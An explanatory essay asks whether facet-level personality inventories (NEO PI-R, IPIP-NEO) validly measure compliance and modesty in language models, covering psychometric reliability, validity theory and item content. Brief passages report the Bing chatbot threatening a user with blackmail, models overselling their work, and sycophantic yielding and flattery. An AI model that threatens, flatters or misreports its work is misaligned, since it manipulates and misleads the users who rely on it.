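# Do facet-level personality inventories such as the NEO PI-R validly measure compliance and modesty in language models?

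## What a facet score claims, and what it could mean for a language model

The Revised NEO Personality Inventory (NEO PI-R) is a 240-statement questionnaire that psychologists use to describe adult personality. Psychologists Paul Costa and Robert McCrae built it around five broad traits, or domains: neuroticism, extraversion, openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness. Each domain splits into six narrower traits, called facets, each with its own scale. The facets of agreeableness are trust, straightforwardness, altruism, compliance, modesty and tender-mindedness. Compliance here means how a person reacts to conflict, whether by yielding and forgiving or by fighting back. It does not mean following a user's or developer's instructions. Modesty means a low or unassuming estimate of oneself compared with others. Because the NEO PI-R is a commercial product, many researchers prefer the IPIP-NEO,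 a family of free questionnaires that draw on the International Personality Item Pool and cover the same thirty facets. Its version of compliance is named "cooperation".

Researchers now administer such questionnaires to large language models and treat the scores as descriptions of the models. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) give three reasons to care whether models have stable, measurable dispositions: their everyday usability, the assessment of their safety, and their growing use as stand-ins for human research participants. Compliance and modesty bear directly on the first two, because someone who relies on a model's advice would like to know whether it gives way in a dispute and whether it overrates its own work.

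### From eight answers to one score

A person who fills in the NEO PI-R rates each statement from 1 to 5, where 1 means "strongly disagree" according to UBC Sauder's short guide to the test, *NEO Personality Inventory-Revised (NEO PI-R)*. Each facet has eight statements. Suppose that four of the statements on the modesty scale are modest and four are boastful, and that someone answers 4, 4, 5 and 3 to the modest ones and 2, 2, 1 and 3 to the boastful ones. The boastful statements are reverse-keyed, meaning that agreement lowers the score, so the scorer subtracts each of those four answers from 6 to get 4, 4, 5 and 3. The eight numbers add up to 32, on a scale from 8 to 40.

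On its own 32 means little. The scorer compares it with the results of a norm group, a large sample of people who took the same test, and converts it into a T score, a scale on which the norm group has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10:

T = 50 + 10 × (raw score − norm mean) / norm standard deviation

If the norm group averaged 27 with a standard deviation of 4, the result is 62.5. If scores follow a bell curve, the person scored higher than roughly 89 per cent of the group. The result depends on which group is used, and California POST's *NEO PI-R*, a description of the test for personnel selection, mentions separate norms for men and women as well as combined ones.

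Anyone who reports this score assumes that modesty exists, that the eight answers reflect it, and that this respondent has more of it than most of the norm group. Each assumption needs its own defence when the respondent is a language model, and the comparison with the norm group looks odd because that group consists of people.

### What a score has to live up to

Psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, begins with reliability, which means that repeating a procedure should give much the same result. People may be retested weeks or years later, but a model carries nothing over from one session to the next unless someone supplies it. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, therefore divides reliability for models into several kinds of agreement. Scores should agree between independent runs of the same prompt, between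 differently worded prompts with the same meaning, and across technical settings and versions of the model.

Internal consistency is the degree to which the items of one scale go together. People who say that they rarely praise themselves should also tend to deny that they boast. The usual index is Cronbach's alpha, which in its standardised form depends only on the number of items, k, and their average correlation, r, after the scorer has turned the reverse-keyed items round:

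alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Eight items with an average correlation of only 0.25 give an alpha of 0.73. A high alpha is evidence that the answers have something in common, but it doesn't show what. Meyer and colleagues point out that a habit of agreeing with everything can make items correlate just as a shared trait would, at least when most of the items are scored in the same direction.

Factor analysis is a method for finding a few underlying dimensions that would account for the correlations among many items. If statements about boasting form one cluster and statements about quarrelling form another, the analysis will return two factors, which the analyst might label modesty and compliance. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the attribute it is named after. A modesty scale that mostly measures low mood could be perfectly reliable and still have very little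 construct validity.

Measurement invariance means that items relate to the trait in the same way in two groups. If equally modest Finns and Americans differ in how readily they admit to boasting, a gap between their average scores is no evidence of a gap in modesty. Lin requires a strict form of invariance for any comparison of average scores between models and people, in which even the trait levels at which respondents move from one answer to the next must match. A T score calculated for a model from human norms is such a comparison.

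According to *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, issued jointly by the American Educational Research Association and two other professional bodies, validity applies to a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use, not to the test itself. The 2014 edition lists five kinds of evidence that can support an interpretation: content (whether the items cover the attribute and suit the respondents), response process (how respondents arrive at their answers), the internal structure of the scale, the scale's relations to other measures and to behaviour, and the consequences of testing. Under Standard 1.4, which the California State Personnel Board reproduces in its selection manual, anyone who uses a test for a purpose for which it has not been validated must justify that use. Testing a language model is such a purpose, however well the test has been validated in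 humans. The following sections cover content, response process, internal structure and behaviour in turn.

### How a language model comes to answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe text generation as a loop. Given a sequence of tokens w₁ … wₙ, the network computes a probability for every possible next token, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). Software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again. In pretraining, developers adjust the network to predict a vast body of human writing as accurately as possible. The result is a base model, which will plausibly continue almost any text, including a boastful monologue.

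Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model is rewarded for replies that people, or another model acting as a critic, judge to be better. Developers use it to suppress toxic or unsafe text and to give the assistant a friendly, helpful and polite manner. Meyer and colleagues note that some developers publish detailed specifications of the values and personality they intend. A chatbot's humble answer may therefore come from patterns in human writing, a deliberate decision by a company, or both.

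Several choices in how a researcher gives a questionnaire to a model can change the score. One is whether to ask all the items in a single conversation or start a new chat for each. In a single conversation, the model's earlier answers become part of its input. Language models are very good at continuing patterns, so the answers may agree with one another for that reason alone. Lin warns that unusually high internal consistency can be a sign that the model is producing a coherent story instead of responding to each item separately. Meyer and colleagues used a new chat for each item when they gave the 300-item IPIP-NEO to 56 post-trained models, and they kept the wording that human respondents had seen.

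Researchers must also decide what counts as the answer. Meyer and colleagues used software to constrain what the 46 open models in their sample could generate, and searched the replies of the ten proprietary models for a valid response. Where the probabilities are accessible, researchers can use them directly instead of sampling an answer. Suppose a model assigns the digits 1 to 5 probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01 in reply to "I boast about my virtues". The most likely answer is 1, but the weighted average is 1.61, which reflects the 25% chance of a 2 that a single sampled answer would usually miss.

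Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. The software divides the network's raw token scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities, so a low temperature favours the most likely token and a high one makes the probabilities more even. At zero, the software always takes the most likely token. Even then, according to Lin, replies can change between runs because of rounding in the computation, changes to the provider's machines and unannounced updates to the model. Lin suggests 5 to 100 independent runs, or enough to estimate the mean to within about 0.2 points on a five-point scale.

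### Four explanations of one answer

Suppose a model answers 1, "strongly disagree", to "I boast about my virtues". That is the most modest answer available on a modesty scale. Why did the model give it?

A model may reject a self-praising statement because training has given it a lasting tendency to avoid self-praise in all sorts of situations. Anyone who reads a facet score in the ordinary way assumes this explanation.

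The answer could also be a trained self-description. If developers reward replies in which the assistant speaks humbly of itself, the model learns to describe itself humbly. That training does not guarantee restraint when the model summarises its own code or argues that its solution beats a rival's. People can also be wrong about how much they boast, but they can remember years of their own conduct, while a model in a fresh chat has no memory of earlier conversations.

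The answer could also reflect a character that the prompt has set up. If the opening message announces a helpful assistant, a humble answer is the natural continuation. The same is true if a persona prompt, which tells the model to answer as a described character, describes a shy librarian. If it describes a boxer on the eve of a title fight, an immodest answer is the natural continuation.

Finally, an answer may reflect response bias, a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale whatever the item says. A model biased towards low numbers will give a 1 to both a boastful statement and a modest one. In the most extreme cases, five of the 56 models that Meyer and colleagues tested returned the same number for every item of the IPIP-NEO, including those on modesty and cooperation. All five were open models, ranging from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to TildeOpen-30b.

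The explanations lead to different predictions when a researcher varies the test. In the table, the reversed item is a modest counterpart such as "I rarely praise myself".

| Explanation | Item reversed | Prompt reworded | Sessions separated | Behaviour observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting disposition | Agrees with the modest item | Same answer | Same answer | Little self-praise across many tasks |
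| Trained self-description | Agrees with the modest item | Same answer, as long as the question is plainly about the assistant | Same answer | No dependable link; the model may still oversell its work |
| Character set up by the prompt | Agrees with the modest item | Answer changes when the new wording suggests someone else | Same answer if the prompt fixes the character, otherwise variable | Matches the answer only while the character lasts |
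| Response bias | Disagrees with the modest item as well | Survives a new wording of the statement; may flip when the options change order or labels | Same answer | No link |

Reversal exposes response bias in a way that repetition cannot, because a model with a fixed preference for the number 1 will answer consistently every time. Rewording helps only if the researcher separates changes to the description of the respondent, which can elicit a different character, from changes to the labels on the answer options, which disrupt a bias towards a number or position. A lasting disposition and a trained self-description are the hardest causes to tell apart. They predict nearly the same questionnaire answers and differ mainly in the behaviour they predict, so the questionnaire alone cannot establish that a model is modest in the sense a facet score implies. A model may also have both learned to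 call itself modest and come to favour low numbers, in which case the useful question is how much of the variation in scores each cause explains.

### Must the modesty exist?

In *The Concept of Validity* (2004), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue that a test is valid if the attribute it measures exists and variations in that attribute cause variations in the results. A mercury thermometer is valid because temperature exists and changes in it move the mercury. This realist account departs from the tradition that Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl began in 1955, in which a test gains support when its correlations with other measures match what theory predicts. Borsboom and colleagues want researchers to study how the attribute affects the answers instead.

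Of the four explanations, only the lasting disposition satisfies both conditions. A trained self-description fails even in a model that happens to be modest, because the modesty doesn't produce the answer. Response bias does produce answers, but it is not modesty. Lin questions whether the trait exists in a model at all, arguing that psychologists can reasonably assume that embodied human minds have traits such as conscientiousness but cannot assume the same of a statistical model.

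Lin responds by redefining the trait as a pattern in the model's behaviour. Conscientiousness could then mean orderly, carefully structured output, since a model cannot have effortful self-discipline. Modesty might similarly mean a low rate of self-praise. Lin adds that researchers should name the behaviour they measured and use the human term only when they have demonstrated that the measurements are equivalent. This is the best reply to the existence condition, and it works because a rate of self-praise is real. The causal condition still has to be met, because a rate only summarises behaviour. Someone would have to show that whatever produces the behaviour also produces the answers to the questionnaire.

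Defenders of model scores can add that human inventories also struggle to meet this standard. Borsboom himself has developed a theory in which mental disorders arise from symptoms that act on one another. If human modesty were similarly a set of habits that influence one another, no single attribute would lie behind the eight answers, but the score might still be useful. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, finds that psychologists have neglected even the older, correlational standard, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown. This is a fair answer to anyone who would dismiss model scores on principle, but it is not evidence that those scores are valid.

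The causal condition also affects studies of a single model. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that a causal interpretation of differences between people does not carry over to an individual. Researchers who study many models can test whether the more modest ones give more modest answers, but a single score from one model has no variation that modesty could have caused. Researchers can create variation by altering the model and checking whether its answers change accordingly. They have more control over the model than anyone has over a human personality.

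### One character or many

When a person fills in a questionnaire, the score describes that person. Shanahan and colleagues deny that a language model has a comparable self. They write that with a chatbot "it is role-play all the way down", and they picture the model as a simulator that can generate endlessly many characters, none of which is its true self.

Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it. The chatbot gives answers that fit its earlier ones without settling on an object at the start, and if the user gives up, it names something that fits them all. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. Modesty could work the same way. Eight humble answers in one conversation might all suit a humble character who did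 not exist before the first answer, and the next conversation might produce a different character. This is a strong reason to use separate sessions. Shanahan and colleagues propose regenerating a reply many times to distinguish what the model makes up on the spot, which varies widely, from what its parameters encode, which varies little. An answer that stayed the same across fresh chats would thus point to something in the model, although a trained self-description would stay the same too.

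The best reply is in the article by Shanahan and colleagues. They focus on the base model and write that the effect of fine-tuning on their metaphor is unclear, and that the line between the simulator and its characters may start to break down. All 56 models in the sample of Meyer and colleagues had been through post-training. If that training produces the same character in nearly every conversation, a score for the character describes what users actually meet, and users lose little by not knowing whether anything lies behind it. Shanahan and colleagues reason similarly about harm, because a chatbot with access to email or a bank account can do real damage even if it is only playing a part.

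This reply means, however, that a score describes at best the default assistant under ordinary prompts. A long or hostile conversation can bring out a different character. In February 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on a version of GPT-4, reported that it had threatened one person with blackmail and declared its love for another. A high compliance score from the polite default assistant would have been a poor guide to how the chatbot behaved in those conversations.

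## How the NEO PI-R facets were built and tested in people

Psychologists who read a facet score as a description of a person rely on more than four decades of work on the inventory. The evidence is good for the five domains and uneven for the thirty facets. Compliance performs about as well as the average facet on most tests, but modesty does not fit neatly within Agreeableness, the domain to which it is assigned.

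### From three domains to thirty facets

Costa and McCrae published the first version of the inventory in 1978. It covered neuroticism, extraversion and openness, whose initials gave the inventory its name. *Standardization of the NEO-PI-3 in the Greek general population* (Fountoulakis, Siamouli and colleagues, 2014), which recounts this history, dates the addition of agreeableness and conscientiousness to 1985. These two domains had no facets at first, so a low agreeableness score did not distinguish a quarrelsome person from a conceited one.

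Costa, McCrae and Dye (1991) supplied the missing scales in *Facet scales for agreeableness and conscientiousness*. Their literature review suggested distinctions within each domain. They then found preliminary evidence in pilot studies that the new scales were valid, and ran item analyses in a large sample. An item analysis correlates each statement with the total score on the other statements in its scale, so that test builders can drop statements that correlate weakly. The Revised NEO Personality Inventory followed in 1992. A later edition, the NEO-PI-3, has the same number of items and the same facets.

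Psychologists therefore included compliance and modesty in the inventory because they judged them to be useful distinctions, and tested them statistically afterwards. Other psychologists have divided traits differently. HEXACO, a rival model with six domains, places modesty in a domain called honesty-humility instead of in agreeableness.

### Building a free equivalent

Most studies of language models use the IPIP-NEO. Its statements come from the International Personality Item Pool, a free stock of 1,252 statements that the psychologist Lewis Goldberg presented at a conference in 1996. *Measuring thirty facets of the Five Factor Model* (Johnson, 2014) describes how Goldberg turned the stock into scales. He correlated people's answers to every statement with their scores on all thirty NEO PI-R facets. A statement became a candidate for a facet if it correlated more strongly with that facet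 than with any other. For each facet, Goldberg took the five candidates with the highest positive correlations and the five with the highest negative ones, though he relaxed this balance when one side was clearly better. He then replaced near-duplicates, removed statements that strayed from the common theme, and exchanged any statement that lowered Cronbach's alpha. The finished scales had ten statements per facet, or 300 in all.

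A statement thus belongs to the cooperation scale largely because people who scored high on NEO PI-R compliance tended to agree with it, or to disagree with it if it was reverse-keyed. Goldberg's procedure could not settle whether a language model's answers to the same statements also correlate, and the question remains open.

In people the match is close. Johnson used a community sample from Eugene and Springfield in Oregon, in which up to 501 people had completed both questionnaires. The ten-item cooperation scale correlated .72 with NEO PI-R compliance, and the ten-item modesty scale correlated .71 with NEO PI-R modesty. The average for all thirty facets was .73. Two scales that measured exactly the same trait would still correlate below 1, because each contains random error, and psychologists often correct for this:

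corrected r = observed r / √(alpha of scale 1 × alpha of scale 2)

Johnson gives average alphas of .80 for the IPIP-NEO and .75 for the NEO PI-R. Corrected for this unreliability, an observed correlation of .73 between the two inventories rises to .94, so they measure very similar but not quite identical things.

Johnson later cut the 300 items to 120. Using the answers of 21,588 people who had taken the long form online, he removed the item that correlated least with the rest of its scale, recalculated, and repeated the process until each scale had four items. He then reread the remaining items, replaced repetitive ones and compared their content with that of the NEO PI-R. He prioritized internal consistency over an even mix of regular and reverse-keyed items, a choice that matters for response bias. The shorter scales were somewhat less accurate. Cooperation correlated .62 with NEO PI-R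 compliance, and modesty correlated .64 with NEO PI-R modesty, compared with an average of .66.

It also made the modesty scale in the 120-item form measure self-regard more than bragging. Two of the scale's four statements concern having a high opinion of oneself, and each correlated .71 with the other three. The only statement about boasting correlated .32 with the others.

Johnson argues that similar content and high correlations make it more likely that evidence for the NEO PI-R also applies to the IPIP-NEO. That is reasonable for human respondents, but the same people filled in both questionnaires, so anything that distorted their answers to one, such as a flattering self-image, probably distorted both sets of answers and raised the correlation. The evidence also can't support the IPIP-NEO any better than it supports the NEO PI-R.

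### Consistency and stability

Fountoulakis and colleagues report NEO PI-R alphas of .86 to .92 for the domains and .56 to .81 for the facets. Much of the gap arises because a domain has 48 items and a facet has eight. American alphas are .68 for compliance and .70 for modesty. By the formula for standardised alpha, eight items reach those values when they correlate with one another at about .21 and .23 on average, so the answers overlap but much of the variation in each is not shared with the others.

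An alpha of .70 leaves a wide margin of error around an individual's score. The standard error of measurement is the typical distance between an observed score and the score a perfectly reliable test would give. It equals the standard deviation multiplied by √(1 − alpha). For an alpha of .70 on the T scale, which has a standard deviation of 10, that is about 5.5 points. The person with a modesty score of 62 in the earlier example would have a 95 per cent range of roughly 51 to 73, from barely above average to exceptionally modest. Johnson cites a common rule that .70 is enough for early research but .95 is desirable for important decisions about individuals, and advises against using the short facet scales for such decisions.

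Bürger, Münscher and Herzberg (2024), in *High sensitivity groups with distinct personality patterns*, gave the German NEO PI-R to 1,102 adults and reported the alphas from this sample alongside those in the German manual. Kajonius and Johnson (2019), in *Assessing the Structure of the Five Factor Model of Personality*, analysed responses to the 120-item IPIP-NEO from 320,128 Americans who had completed it on a website in return for feedback.

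| Questionnaire | Respondents | Compliance or cooperation | Modesty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEO inventory, English | Americans | .68 | .70 | Fountoulakis and colleagues |
| NEO-PI-3, Greek | 734 adults | .65 | .30 | Fountoulakis and colleagues |
| NEO PI-R, German | Manual | .70 | .75 | Bürger and colleagues |
| NEO PI-R, German | 1,102 adults | .62 | .74 | Bürger and colleagues |
| IPIP-NEO, 300 items | 501 people in Oregon | .72 | .76 | Johnson |
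| IPIP-NEO, 120 items | The same 501 people | .56 | .63 | Johnson |
| IPIP-NEO, 300 items | 307,313 people online | .77 | .77 | Johnson |
| IPIP-NEO, 120 items | 619,150 people online | .71 | .73 | Johnson |
| IPIP-NEO, 120 items | 320,128 Americans online | .69 | .72 | Kajonius and Johnson |

The Greek alpha for modesty is unusually low at .30. It implies an average correlation of only about .05 between the eight items, so they barely formed a scale in Greek. Fountoulakis translated the inventory, two colleagues translated it back into English, and the original developers checked the result. The same respondents answered the compliance items almost as consistently as Americans do. If a facet scale can fail in a careful translation for a new human population, we can't assume that it works for language models, which differ far more from the people it was designed for.

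Internal consistency is a rather poor guide to reliability, as Henry, Thielmann and colleagues (2022) argue in *Test-retest reliability of the HEXACO-100*. In their study, 416 people took the HEXACO inventory twice, 13 days apart. The median correlation between the two occasions was .88 for domains, .81 for facets and .65 for single items. A person's answer to one statement is therefore much less reliable than a facet score, which averages out some of the variation in single answers.

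Fountoulakis and colleagues cite retest correlations for the thirty NEO PI-R facets of .70 to .91 after one week and .57 to .82 after ten years. In the manual's figures, agreeableness was the least stable domain over several years, at .63, while the other four lay between .79 and .83. A correlation of .63 is still substantial. People who are more agreeable than others mostly stay that way, which is a large part of what psychologists mean by a disposition.

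### Where the two facets fit

Factor analysis tests whether the facets group into five domains as the inventory's design requires. A facet's loading on a factor shows how strongly the two go together, usually on a scale from −1 to 1. The best-known evidence across cultures comes from a procedure called Procrustes rotation. The analyst extracts five factors from the new sample, turns them until they lie as close as possible to the American ones, and then calculates how similar the two sets of loadings are:

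congruence = Σ(xᵢ × yᵢ) / √(Σxᵢ² × Σyᵢ²)

Here xᵢ is a facet's loading in one sample and yᵢ is its loading in the other. A value of 1 means the two patterns are proportional. In the Greek data, the five factors had values between .94 and .97. Compliance loaded .73 on agreeableness, and modesty loaded .48.

Rotating one factor solution towards another makes the two look more alike, so Fountoulakis and colleagues compared their results with rotations of random data. Compliance and modesty both showed higher congruence than 99 per cent of those rotations. However, a confirmatory factor analysis, which allowed each facet to load only on its own domain, fitted the Greek data poorly. In that model compliance loaded .41 on agreeableness and modesty only .28, below the .32 that the team's own convention treats as poor. The broad five-factor pattern thus replicates well, but the stricter model that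 assigns each facet to a single domain does not.

Modesty's link to agreeableness is also weak outside the Greek data. In Johnson's online sample of 307,313 people, the ten-item modesty scale loaded .49 on agreeableness, compared with .81 for cooperation, and −.34 on extraversion. Kajonius and Johnson found agreeableness loadings of .46 for modesty and .72 for cooperation when they let every facet load on every factor. They then fitted a separate model to each domain, in which the items load on their facet and the six facets load on the domain. In the agreeableness model, cooperation loaded .64 but modesty only .13, which means that agreeableness accounts for less than 2 per cent of the differences in modesty.

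The same data gave .46 in one analysis and .13 in another, perhaps because the second modeled agreeableness alone. Schimmack objects to models that treat one domain at a time because they leave out the links between a facet and the other four domains. Modest people tend to be less extraverted, while trusting and altruistic people tend to be more so. Leaving out these opposite links could hide much of what modesty shares with trust and altruism, so the .13 probably understates modesty's connection to agreeableness. But Kajonius and Johnson also found, in a further model, that two modesty statements about having a high opinion of oneself had loadings of .05 and .09 on general agreeableness and about .9 on modesty itself. The modesty scale therefore measures something coherent that is mostly distinct from agreeableness.

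When a study of a language model reports only domain scores, the model's agreeableness score is weak evidence about its modesty, even if the test otherwise works as it does in people.

Cooperation has a different problem in the short form. When Johnson analysed answers from 619,150 people to the 120-item version, the four-item cooperation scale loaded .70 on the neuroticism factor, in the direction of low neuroticism, and only .41 on agreeableness. Anger had the strongest loading on the neuroticism factor, at −.72. People who lose their temper easily are likely to yell and seek revenge, so a short scale built around those behaviours will partly measure calmness. The ten-item cooperation scale loaded only −.22 on neuroticism.

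Kajonius and Johnson used the same 120 items and found the opposite order, with cooperation loading .72 on agreeableness and −.22 on neuroticism. The difference comes at least partly from the method. A factor analysis finds a space in which the facets lie, but the analyst decides how to place the axes. Johnson kept them at right angles, while Kajonius and Johnson allowed other angles. Turning the two axes in Johnson's solution by about 15 degrees would have given cooperation equal loadings on both. The short scale therefore lies between the two domains rather than mainly measuring low neuroticism, and a high score may come from a willingness to yield or simply from an even temper.

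### What acquaintances and twins add

Observer ratings provide an outside check on the evidence so far, which only compares people's answers with more of their own answers. Johnson had 160 people complete the 300-item IPIP-NEO, and acquaintances then read a short description of each facet and rated the person on it from very low to very high. For cooperation, self-reports and ratings correlated at .25 with both the ten-item and four-item scales. For modesty, the correlation was .22 with ten items and .24 with four. The average over all thirty facets was .37 for the long scales and .34 for the short ones, and depression reached .61.

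A correlation of .25 means that the self-report and the rating share about 6 per cent of their variance. One acquaintance's rating on one scale is unreliable, which lowers the correlation. With only 160 people, the 95 per cent confidence interval also runs from about .10 to .39, so chance could explain part of the shortfall. But correlations were low across the whole domain, averaging .25 for the six long agreeableness facets, and Johnson notes that studies typically find the weakest agreement there. He suggests that the judge and the person judged differ in their motives and in what they can see. Mottus found that agreement between raters was moderately related to how observable an item was and how evaluative, meaning how strongly it implied praise or blame. Modesty is hard to observe, since people can keep a high opinion of themselves private, and both modesty and compliance are plainly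 evaluative.

In the Oregon sample, acquaintances rated 420 people on the five domains, using two other questionnaires. Cooperation correlated between .29 and .40 with these ratings of agreeableness. Modesty correlated between .07 and .10, near the threshold for statistical significance, so people who described themselves as modest did not seem noticeably more agreeable to their acquaintances.

Twin studies ask a different question, namely whether the scores reflect lasting differences that run in families for genetic reasons. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins about half of those that vary, so a simple estimate of heritability doubles the difference between their correlations:

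heritability = 2 × (r for identical twins − r for fraternal twins)

Jang (1996) applied twin methods to the five domains and their NEO PI-R facets in *Heritability of the Big Five Personality Dimension*, when geneticists had paid the inventory little attention. In such a study, if identical twins correlated .45 on modesty and fraternal twins .25, heritability would be .40, meaning that genetic differences accounted for 40 per cent of the variation in scores. Mottus, Sinick and colleagues (2019) studied individual items in *Personality characteristics below facets*, using data from 6,287 people in six countries. They removed from each item what it shared with its facet, and found that the remainder still showed stability over time, agreement between raters and heritability.

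Heritable scores are unlikely to reflect only passing moods or random answers. But heritability does not prove that a scale measures the trait it is named for, because a modesty scale that measured low self-esteem would be heritable too. The results for single items also make total scores harder to interpret. Two people can get the same modesty score from different answers, and those differences partly reflect real features of the people rather than noise that cancels out in the total.

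### Flattering answers

The NEO PI-R has no scale for detecting people who present themselves too favourably. The psychologist Thomas Widiger criticised this omission in a review of the inventory, arguing that its developers could not take honesty for granted, especially when a job or a court case was at stake. Costa and McCrae did include simpler checks. Bürger and colleagues describe two questions at the end of the form, one of which asks whether the respondent has tried to answer honestly and accurately. In their sample of 1,151, 19 answers failed these checks. Such questions can catch careless people who admit it, but they don't catch people who deliberately flatter themselves and then claim to have answered honestly.

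People can fake their answers. *The "g" in Faking* (Geiger, Olderbak and colleagues, 2018) reviews experiments in which participants who were told to fake shifted their scores on all five domains by similar amounts. Real job applicants mainly adjust conscientiousness and neuroticism. These results are for whole domains, so they don't show how much people fake compliance or modesty in particular.

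Defenders of the questionnaires reply that scores still predict job performance, over and above intelligence tests, even though applicants fake. Geiger and colleagues think the ability to fake may explain this. They asked 210 people to fill in personality items as if applying for three different jobs, and scored how closely each person's answers matched an ideal profile based on ratings by people who did the work. Those with more general knowledge faked better. Since cognitive ability also helps people do their jobs, a faked score might predict performance without being a good measure of personality. Language models are trained on an enormous amount of text about what employers, and people in general, consider desirable, so we should be equally suspicious of a good profile from a model.

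The inventory's best check on self-flattering answers is its observer version, in which someone who knows the person, and has less reason to flatter, answers the same items. This check is weakest for the agreeableness facets, because acquaintances' ratings and self-reports agree least on them. A person who wants to look good may also deny boasting but be reluctant to claim a low opinion of themselves, so the pressure to make a good impression can raise scores on some modesty items and lower them on others.

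### Contradictory answers

Toomela (2025), in *If Gordon Allport was right*, argues against adding up ratings at all. Allport, an early personality psychologist, held that people's behaviour is inconsistent and depends on the situation, so nobody has a fixed amount of a trait. Toomela reanalysed the NEO PI-R answers of 870 Estonian men, mostly from the military, and replicated the main results in a second study of 1,423 people with a shorter version.

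Toomela first turned the reverse-keyed items round and then calculated a consistency index. For one domain it is:

consistency = |agreements − disagreements| / (agreements + disagreements)

The consistency score ignores neutral answers and runs from 0, when a person's answers split evenly, to 1, when they all point the same way. The median for the whole test was .44, equivalent to a split of 72 to 28, and only one man in 864 was perfectly consistent. Half of the men chose the neutral option for at least 27 per cent of the items, and Toomela points out that "undecided" might mean "it depends" or "I don't understand" instead of a middling amount of the trait.

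Two men had the same moderately low neuroticism score of 66, but one gave 4 answers out of 35 that pointed towards high neuroticism and the other gave 11 out of 37. Toomela also compared the most consistent third of the better-educated men with the least consistent third. In the most consistent third, the five domains mostly appeared as expected, although modesty loaded about equally on two factors. In the least consistent third, agreeableness did not appear as a recognisable factor.

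In reply to an earlier analysis of these data, supporters of the five-factor theory had argued that the expected structure failed to appear among some of the men because they lacked the verbal and cognitive skills to describe themselves accurately. Toomela reasonably answers that even the men who scored lowest on a test of abstract verbal thinking were less consistent on items that mention a situation than on items that do not. They could hardly have shown this pattern without understanding the questions.

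A more serious weakness is that the index treats real differences between facets as inconsistency. A man who trusts people, avoids quarrels and thinks very highly of himself will give conflicting answers within agreeableness without contradicting himself. The inventory has facets because such people exist. The index also largely measures how extreme someone's domain scores are, since a person of average agreeableness will accept some agreeable statements, reject others and so receive a low value. Picking the least consistent third therefore means picking people near the middle of the domains, whose totals differ little. In such a group, correlations between facets shrink and the factors become less distinct, even if the traits are real.

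This objection does not undermine Toomela's comparison of equal scores, because the two men with 66 points did answer differently. The comparison also fits the finding by Mottus and colleagues that single items carry lasting information of their own. The same total on the modesty scale may come from eight mildly modest answers or from strong denials of boasting mixed with frank self-admiration, and a researcher has to look at the individual answers to tell which.

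## What the compliance and modesty items ask, and whether they apply to a model

*Modeling human temperament and character on the basis of combined theoretical approaches* summarises the compliance facet as deferring to others, tending to forgive and forget, and inhibiting anger. It describes modesty as being humble without having low self-esteem. *Discrepancies between implicit and explicit self-concepts of intelligence*, a study that used the German NEO PI-R, adds to this description of modesty a tendency to play down one's own achievements.

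The *Revised NEO Personality Inventory Interpretive Report* (Costa and McCrae, 2000) describes the facets in everyday words for a sample client, a 40-year-old man. His compliance T score of 47 is average, so the report describes him as someone who holds his own in conflicts but is willing to forgive and forget. His modesty score of 38 is low, and the report describes him as "quite proud of himself and his accomplishments".

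Johnson's 120-item IPIP-NEO has four statements for cooperation ("Love a good fight", "Yell at people", "Insult people" and "Get back at others") and four for modesty ("Believe that I am better than others", "Think highly of myself", "Have a high opinion of myself" and "Boast about my virtues"). Agreeing with any of the eight lowers the score for that facet, so a model that tends to agree with statements regardless of content would score lower on both facets, and one that tends to disagree would score higher.

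### Fighting, yelling, insulting and getting even

"Insult people" is the easiest cooperation statement to apply to a model, because anyone with transcripts can count the insults. It is harder to decide how many insults make the statement accurate. A chatbot that insults the user in one conversation out of 100,000, and holds 100 million conversations a day, insults 1,000 people a day. A person with that record could hardly deny the statement, yet almost no user would ever see an insult. The choice of "very inaccurate" as the true answer depends on whether we treat the model as one individual taking part in all these conversations or treat each conversation as a separate occasion.

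The item "Yell at people" literally applies only to a respondent with a voice. Abuse in capital letters might count as the written equivalent, and a model that produces speech could raise its volume. But when a text-only model denies yelling, the denial is true simply because the model has no voice, so it isn't evidence of how the model handles a quarrel.

The item "Get back at others" requires a wrong, some record of it and a later opportunity to retaliate. A model in a fresh chat has none of these. Retaliation is possible within a long conversation, or in a system that keeps notes between sessions, so the item can be true of some models in some settings. Forgiveness, one of the compliance facet's three parts, also depends on the setting, since a model with no record of yesterday's abuse has not forgiven it.

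The item "Love a good fight" covers both conduct and enjoyment. Researchers could check the conduct by offering a model a choice between a debate and another task, or by seeing whether it prolongs disputes that the user wants to end. They have no agreed way to check the enjoyment. People can also show the conduct without the enjoyment, as when a barrister argues every day and hates it.

All four statements are about aggression, not deference. This matters less in people, because Goldberg chose statements whose answers correlated with scores on the full NEO compliance scale. But we can't assume that a language model that never attacks people also defers to them.

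### Yielding, obeying, flattering and refusing

The compliance facet is easy to confuse with instruction-following because of its name. A model that translates a letter on request is following an instruction, but the request involves no conflict, so the translation is not evidence of how compliant the model is in Costa and McCrae's sense.

Sycophancy comes closer to compliance. A person who drops a correct point to keep the peace is yielding, and a model that does the same is being sycophantic. Flattery, the other half of sycophancy, belongs to a different facet. *Modeling human temperament and character* lists flattering among the opposites of straightforwardness, and Lee and Ashton, in *The HEXACO Personality Inventory*, place it at the low end of their Sincerity scale. A model that yields and flatters should therefore score high on compliance and low on straightforwardness. The two scores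 partly cancel out if a researcher reports only agreeableness.

A model has to stand firm to refuse a harmful request, but it can do so without hostility. The HEXACO scale closest to this part of compliance is Flexibility. Lee and Ashton write that its high scorers accommodate other people's suggestions "even when these may be unreasonable", so a safe model should not score at the top of this scale.

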